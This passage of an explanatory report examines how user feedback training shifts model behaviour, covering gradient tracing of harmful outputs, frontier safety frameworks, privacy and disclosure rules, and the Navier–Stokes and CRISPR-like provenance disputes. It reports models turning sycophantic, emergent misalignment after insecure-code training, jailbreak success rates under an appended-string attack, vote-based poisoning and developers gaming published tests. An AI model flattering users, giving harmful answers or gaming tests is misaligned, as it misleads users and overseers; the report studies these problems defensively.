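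Lineage records can help developers design tests because they show which conditions to imitate. If most thumbs-up come from long, personal conversations on phones, some of the tests should imitate such conversations.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

When a test does find a change, the developer will want to know which examples caused it. Most attempts to answer this use gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that example less likely, so training takes a small step the opposite way. Let $L$ measure how unlikely the model finds some unwanted answer. After one training step of size $\eta$ on an example,

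$$L_{\text{after}}\approx L_{\text{before}}-\eta\;g_{\text{example}}\cdot g_{\text{unwanted}}$$

The last term multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If the total is positive, training on the example makes the unwanted answer more likely, even if the two texts have nothing obvious in common.

A full gradient has one number for each of the model's trainable weights, so storing a gradient for each of a million examples is impractical. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compress them heavily. They reported in October 2026 that this let them process all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight graphics processors.

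Researchers first tested whether gradients could connect insecure code to the harmful answers that emerge after training on it. For two misaligned models, they used gradients to compare 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code with the models' own harmful answers to non-programming questions. If gradients carried no information, a random insecure example would score higher than a random secure one half the time. It did so 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model and 86.5% for a Mistral model. The Qwen result is too weak to identify individual examples confidently. Both tests also required an already misaligned model and a collection of its harmful answers.

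The team then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained several models on the rest. They measured how often an automated attack, which adds a chosen string of characters to a harmful request, got these models to comply.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a language-model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
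| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The column for random removal is needed because training on less data can itself change a model. The attack rate for the largest model fell by 4.7 points, and random removal accounts for 2 of them. In the three smaller models, the gradient method clearly did better than both random removal and a judge that read the text for unsafe content. Scores on general knowledge, maths, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

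Some of the removed data looked harmless. In one collection, the maths examples that the method removed contained Python error messages more often than those it kept. Reddy and colleagues stress that such patterns are only suggestive. The method also removed some plain refusals of harmful requests, which is a reason for caution, since examples with similar gradients may sometimes share a subject rather than an effect on safety.

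Reddy and colleagues suggest that developers could use the method to find data that reinforces sycophancy, but they did not test it on sycophancy or any other specific behaviour. They also worked with fine-tuning examples, which change the model directly. A thumbs-up usually affects the model through a reward model, so a developer would have to trace the behaviour to the answers that earned high scores, and then trace those scores to the ratings. Either step could introduce errors. Gradients are therefore most useful for listing data that may have caused the behaviour, which the developer can then test by retraining without that data.

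### Changes that nobody thought to test

The hardest changes to find are the ones no test covers. One way to look for them is to compare the old and new models without deciding in advance what to look for. The developer gives both models the same large sample of real requests and asks people, or a language model, to describe how the answers differ. Staff then check each suggested difference on new requests, because anyone who reads enough pairs of answers will find patterns that are due to chance.

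Movva and colleagues' method could be adapted to compare a model's old and new versions. If each pair contained one answer from each version, the statistical model could estimate which features distinguish them. Movva and colleagues note that other researchers have already used sparse autoencoders to compare language models.

Another approach, model diffing, compares the models' internals. Reddy and colleagues describe a study that used sparse autoencoders to find internal features associated with a "misaligned persona". The features predicted emergent misalignment, and altering them changed the behaviour. The researchers who ran that study were investigating a problem they already knew about, which is easier than deciding which of many internal differences deserves attention.

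Open-ended comparison can only find behaviour that appears in the sample. If a model behaves badly in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. A 95% chance requires about 30,000 conversations, and a human or automated reviewer still has to recognise the behaviour. A model that encourages only users who like red would be even harder to catch, since each answer might look reasonable on its own.

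New abilities are especially hard to detect because a model may not use one until somebody asks it to. A developer could keep a large archive of tasks from subjects well outside the feedback data that the reference model failed after many attempts, and retry them on later checkpoints. An unexpected success would be worth investigating. But the archive would contain only tasks that someone had thought of, so even if a later checkpoint failed them all, that wouldn't prove the model had gained no new abilities.

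### When safety frameworks require new tests

The largest developers publish frameworks for when they will test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies address how often to evaluate. The 2026 versions of these policies leave companies considerable discretion over small updates.

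The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date, with test results for each, so it should include any updates live on that date. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after finding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

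A small update does not trigger a separate analysis by itself. But the policy compares a new model with those already analysed, not with its immediate predecessor, so many small gains could eventually add up to a significant one. From October 2024, an earlier version called for a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the stage that includes training on feedback. Before that, the period was three months. The current version has no such trigger.

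OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that, for models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will reassess the risks and update its report if it has reason to think that the basis for accepting them has been "materially undermined". This could happen, for example, if further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and can choose not to if their capabilities have not materially changed. The framework says only that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. When it announced the framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

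Tests can also reveal warning signs before a model is released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company tested Astra, then an upcoming model, and concluded from a few days of results that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model.

In *The Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind promises protocols to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "tracked" levels, which call for an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. An unofficial guide to version 3, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, describes assessments when a model is first released outside the company or makes a meaningful jump in capability. Under that rule, a small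 post-training update would not lead to an assessment unless someone had already noticed such a jump.

Several of these triggers depend on a developer knowing that capabilities have changed, and small, frequent updates can make such changes hard to notice. Six months is also a long time between reviews for a product that learns continuously. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company could release almost 900 checkpoints in that time.

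The frameworks also deal with far more severe harms than most of those feedback is known to have caused. OpenAI's framework covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. It also includes harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but OpenAI describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. A chatbot that became slightly more flattering with every update would probably never trigger a dangerous-capability test.

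## What developers disclose about training on user data

Safety frameworks contain almost nothing about how ordinary feedback affects a model. Users have to rely on privacy policies and help pages, which cover what data a company may use but rarely what the model learned from it.

In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison asks what companies mean when they write that they use data "to improve model performance". He wonders whether a model could repeat a secret access key from one of his coding sessions, or reveal his company's plans to a competitor. Most recently, he asks whether his work on a famous maths problem could help a later model solve it for somebody else first. A filter that removes keys and passwords would protect the access key but not the mathematics, because a model can learn an idea without repeating the words.

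### What the policies allow

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on personal use of Codex, as it may with personal ChatGPT conversations, unless the user opts out. OpenAI excludes business accounts and its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. It normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity.

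Anthropic used to leave most consumer chats out of training. In August 2025, it asked people with personal accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, with the switch already set to allow it. Anthropic said it would keep the data for up to five years if a user agreed and for 30 days if not. Separate terms for business customers exclude their data from training by default.

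Google keeps chats with its Gemini assistant for 18 months by default. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google can keep a copy for up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat. Cursor says it won't train on a customer's code if the customer has a setting called Privacy Mode on. Otherwise, it may train on prompts, edits and code.

Rating an answer can override a user's choice to opt out of training. OpenAI's help page has warned that if someone who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company may train on the entire conversation. Anthropic's privacy policy makes a similar exception for feedback. Someone who opted out before discussing an illness could therefore make the whole discussion available for training by giving a thumbs-down to one answer with a wrong dosage. The exception also skews the data, because users who have opted out contribute only the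 conversations they rate.

Opting out later doesn't change a model that has already been trained on the data. The FTC's order against Everalbum was unusual because it required the company to delete the models trained on user data as well as the data itself.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Jennifer King, Kevin Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University, examined 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept them indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. The researchers wrote "appeared" because the policies often left out essential details.

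A study of policies can only show what companies allow themselves to do. A company may reserve the right to train on every chat and then use very few of them. Meta's engineers, for example, discard most of the traffic from its chat characters before training.

### What the law requires

Four recent sets of rules in the European Union and California cover training data or the risks of advanced models, but none requires a developer to report what a model learned from users' data.

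| Rules | What developers must disclose about user data | What they must disclose about the model's behaviour | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU template for public summaries | Whether they trained on it, and which services it came from | Nothing | Everyone |
| EU code of practice | Its source, amount, selection and filtering | Capabilities and tendencies, for the most advanced models | Mostly regulators |
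| California's AB 2013 | Its source, purpose, rough size and dates, and whether it contains personal information | Nothing | Everyone |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing | Assessments of catastrophic risk | Everyone, with some reports going only to the state |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, released in July 2025, has a section on user data. There, developers state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model and whether they used data from their other products, which they describe in general terms. The summary covers fine-tuning as well as initial training, so it should include training on ratings.

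A developer can complete this part truthfully by answering yes and naming its chatbot. Readers won't learn how many conversations it used or whether a thumbs-up affected the reward. OpenAI regularly trains on ratings, so it could probably have given the same answers for the version of GPT-4o that it withdrew and the one it restored.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign must fill in a form on where their data came from, how they chose it and how they removed unsuitable material. They give most of this information to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

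A separate chapter of the code applies to models advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Developers of these models must describe each model's capabilities and "propensities", meaning its tendencies, and explain how it differs from their other models. This is the closest any of the four comes to covering what a model has learned. But developers don't have to connect a tendency to the data that caused it, and the chapter is mainly about severe, large-scale harm.

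California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including how each one serves the system's intended purpose. OpenAI could accurately describe user ratings as a way to make ChatGPT more helpful, and nobody reading that would expect the ratings to teach it flattery. Developers must post the documentation again before releasing an update that materially changes what a system does or how well it works, including through fine-tuning, so this rule too depends on developers noticing the change.

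SB 53, also in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models trained with the most computing power. The largest of these companies must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new or substantially modified model. The law sets about as high a threshold for catastrophic risk as OpenAI's framework does. A habit of flattering people would fall below that threshold, while a dangerous ability would count as a catastrophic risk regardless of the data it came from.

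SB 53 also depends heavily on what companies write in their own frameworks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached OpenAI's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had not applied the safeguards its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that a model needs those safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

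### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. This solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been studying closely related problems for almost a year. Willison recounts that they used Claude and Codex extensively and had a breakthrough on 15 August, when they found a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity.

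Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into Codex. When he learned of OpenAI's result, he asked its staff whether the model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. In his account, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, staff told him that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training. He said he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone.

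OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it became public. It adds that OpenAI considered it unlikely, but could not rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped to improve its models. But the next evening, according to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI told *The New York Times* that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

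The two statements don't contradict each other, because the later one covers only Buckmaster's prompts to Codex since about 9 July. It does not mention Alpöge's prompts, other OpenAI products or the earlier months of the project. The period it covers includes the breakthrough of 15 August, so if it is correct, the model can't have learned the pair's most important results from Buckmaster's Codex sessions.

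OpenAI says it had been training the new model since 28 August, started the maths project on 1 September and had the proof on 5 September. During those days it switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model. The breakthrough came before all of this, so the dates alone don't rule out that it influenced the model through training. A data cut-off before July, an opt-out on Buckmaster's account or a search of the training data could each support OpenAI's later statement.

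The similarity between the two projects is also weak evidence. Buckmaster was suspicious because both used a smooth outside force, which he believed almost nobody else was trying. But the official problem allows such a force, and OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster credits the basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and Popular AI reports that OpenAI's paper places its proof in a line of research that includes their work. Both projects could therefore have drawn on the same public source.

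OpenAI points to differences between the proofs, and its agents also solved a version of the Euler problem that has no external force. Both points are evidence against direct copying, but a model could still learn a general approach from training without learning the details.

OpenAI says it started the project after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, rumours it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. Even a complete record of the training data would not show this kind of influence.

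To settle the question of training, OpenAI would need to produce:

- the type and privacy settings of every account the pair used, with the dates of any changes;
- the data sources and cut-off dates for the new model and the earlier models it was built on, including any text that OpenAI had software rewrite or summarise from users' conversations;
- the results of a search through all of that data for passages and ideas from the drafts.

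The prompts and the agents' logs, with times and a list of the pages the agents opened, would help answer the separate question of whether anyone used the drafts during the project. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts.

If a thorough search found nothing, that would be strong evidence against any influence through training. If it found the drafts, someone would still have to show that they influenced the model. Retraining a model this large without them would be extremely expensive. A cheaper test would check whether the new model assigns a higher probability to an unusual step or mistake found only in the drafts than a model trained before they existed. An independent expert would probably have to do this work in confidence, since OpenAI would not want to share its training data and the mathematicians might not want to share unpublished research.

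### The CRISPR-like discovery

A similar dispute began two weeks later. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had found the system in DNA with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The new system comes from viruses that infect bacteria and contains a similar pattern of repeated DNA, but nobody knows what it does.

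Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic had used this information "to train future versions of the models".

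Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. It said that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that the company's molecular biology team could not see them.

This denial is broader than OpenAI's because it has no time limit and covers all users. But since 2025, Anthropic's terms have allowed it to train on some consumers' chats. Anthropic may not have used that permission for the model in question, or its denial may cover only the transcripts themselves and not text derived from them. The company could clear this up by naming the exact model and stating whether its training data included consumer chats, conversations that users had rated, or anything made from either.

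Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately, and says he can't prove that it did. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports his view that prior scientific knowledge and human guidance probably mattered more than Anthropic suggested. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's technical report describes a search without human intervention, then a second phase in which scientists directed the analysis. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that "many of us" knew about these systems.

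The agents could also have found the pattern independently, because they were searching DNA databases that contained it. Their full logs would show whether they worked towards it from the DNA or went straight to these enzymes, though a model's logs may not record everything that influenced its choices. As in the Navier–Stokes case, the decisive records would be the training data for that version of Claude and the settings on the Copenhagen team's accounts. Mestre's dated drafts could show that his team saw the repeats first, but not whether Claude learned from them.

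### What a useful disclosure would contain

Both disputes are about whether a model learned particular ideas from users. In most documented cases of harm from feedback, the model's tendencies changed instead, and a list of data sources would not have warned anyone. A useful disclosure would therefore need to cover both the data and its effects.

| What to disclose | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Which products and types of account the data came from, and up to what date | Buckmaster and Mestre could not find out whether their drafts had been used |
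| Which reactions counted, and how many users gave them | Only about one message in 1,000 from Meta AI drew a heart |
| What the developer filtered out | Composer learned to make broken tool calls after Cursor discarded them |
| How much each signal affected the model | OpenAI never published the weight it gave to ratings in GPT-4o |
| Which tests the developer ran, and what it did not test | OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy |
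| What changed, including changes nobody can explain | OpenAI measured ChatGPT's goblin habit months before it found the cause |

A signal's weight can be misleading without its scale. For example, ratings with a weight of 0.3 will have more influence than helpfulness with a weight of 0.7 if rating scores vary three times as much.

Publishing a comparison with a second model trained without the feedback signal would be more useful. For example, a developer could say that it trained on ratings from personal accounts up to 1 June, and that the released model flattered users in 12% of test conversations, compared with 8% for a copy trained without the ratings. It could add that it had not tested either model with memory switched on. Most people could understand that, and it would alert outside researchers to the missing test.

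Meta's paper on heart reactions shows that a company can publish much of this. Han and colleagues gave the weights and reported the unwanted effects as well as the gains. But they were describing an experiment, and a company may be less open about a product it sells. When OpenAI promised more openness after the GPT-4o update, it did not commit to a fixed list of what it would disclose.

Disclosures about small groups of users can threaten their privacy. A company could safely report that 2% of its feedback was in Croatian, but reporting that most Croatian corrections about a rare disease came from one hospital might identify a doctor or even a patient.

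Protecting privacy can also make it harder to tell users what happened to their conversations. Once a company has separated conversations from people's names, it can't look up Buckmaster's. It could instead let users submit a passage and have software search the training data for matching text. To stop people from checking whether a stranger's letter is in the data, the company would have to accept only text from the user's own account. Such a search would find copies and close paraphrases but could miss an idea expressed in different words.

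Companies also have reason to keep their methods secret, since competitors could copy a successful set of rewards and filters. This is a better argument for withholding exact settings than for withholding the effects of training, because a competitor learns little from knowing that ratings raised flattery from 8% to 12%. California already lets developers give the size of their datasets in broad ranges, and the EU's code lets regulators see details that the public can't. Regulators could also check a company's claims against its internal records, which readers of a public summary can't do.

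The risk of manipulation depends on which details a company publishes. People who want to plant false facts through votes, as in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues, gain little from learning that votes affect training, because companies already say so in their policies. They would gain more from knowing how many votes a company accepts from one person or how it detects suspicious votes, so companies should keep those details private.

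Developers can also make their disclosed results look better by training models to do well on published tests. To make this harder, they could publish each test's subject, a few example questions and the results, but keep most of the questions secret.
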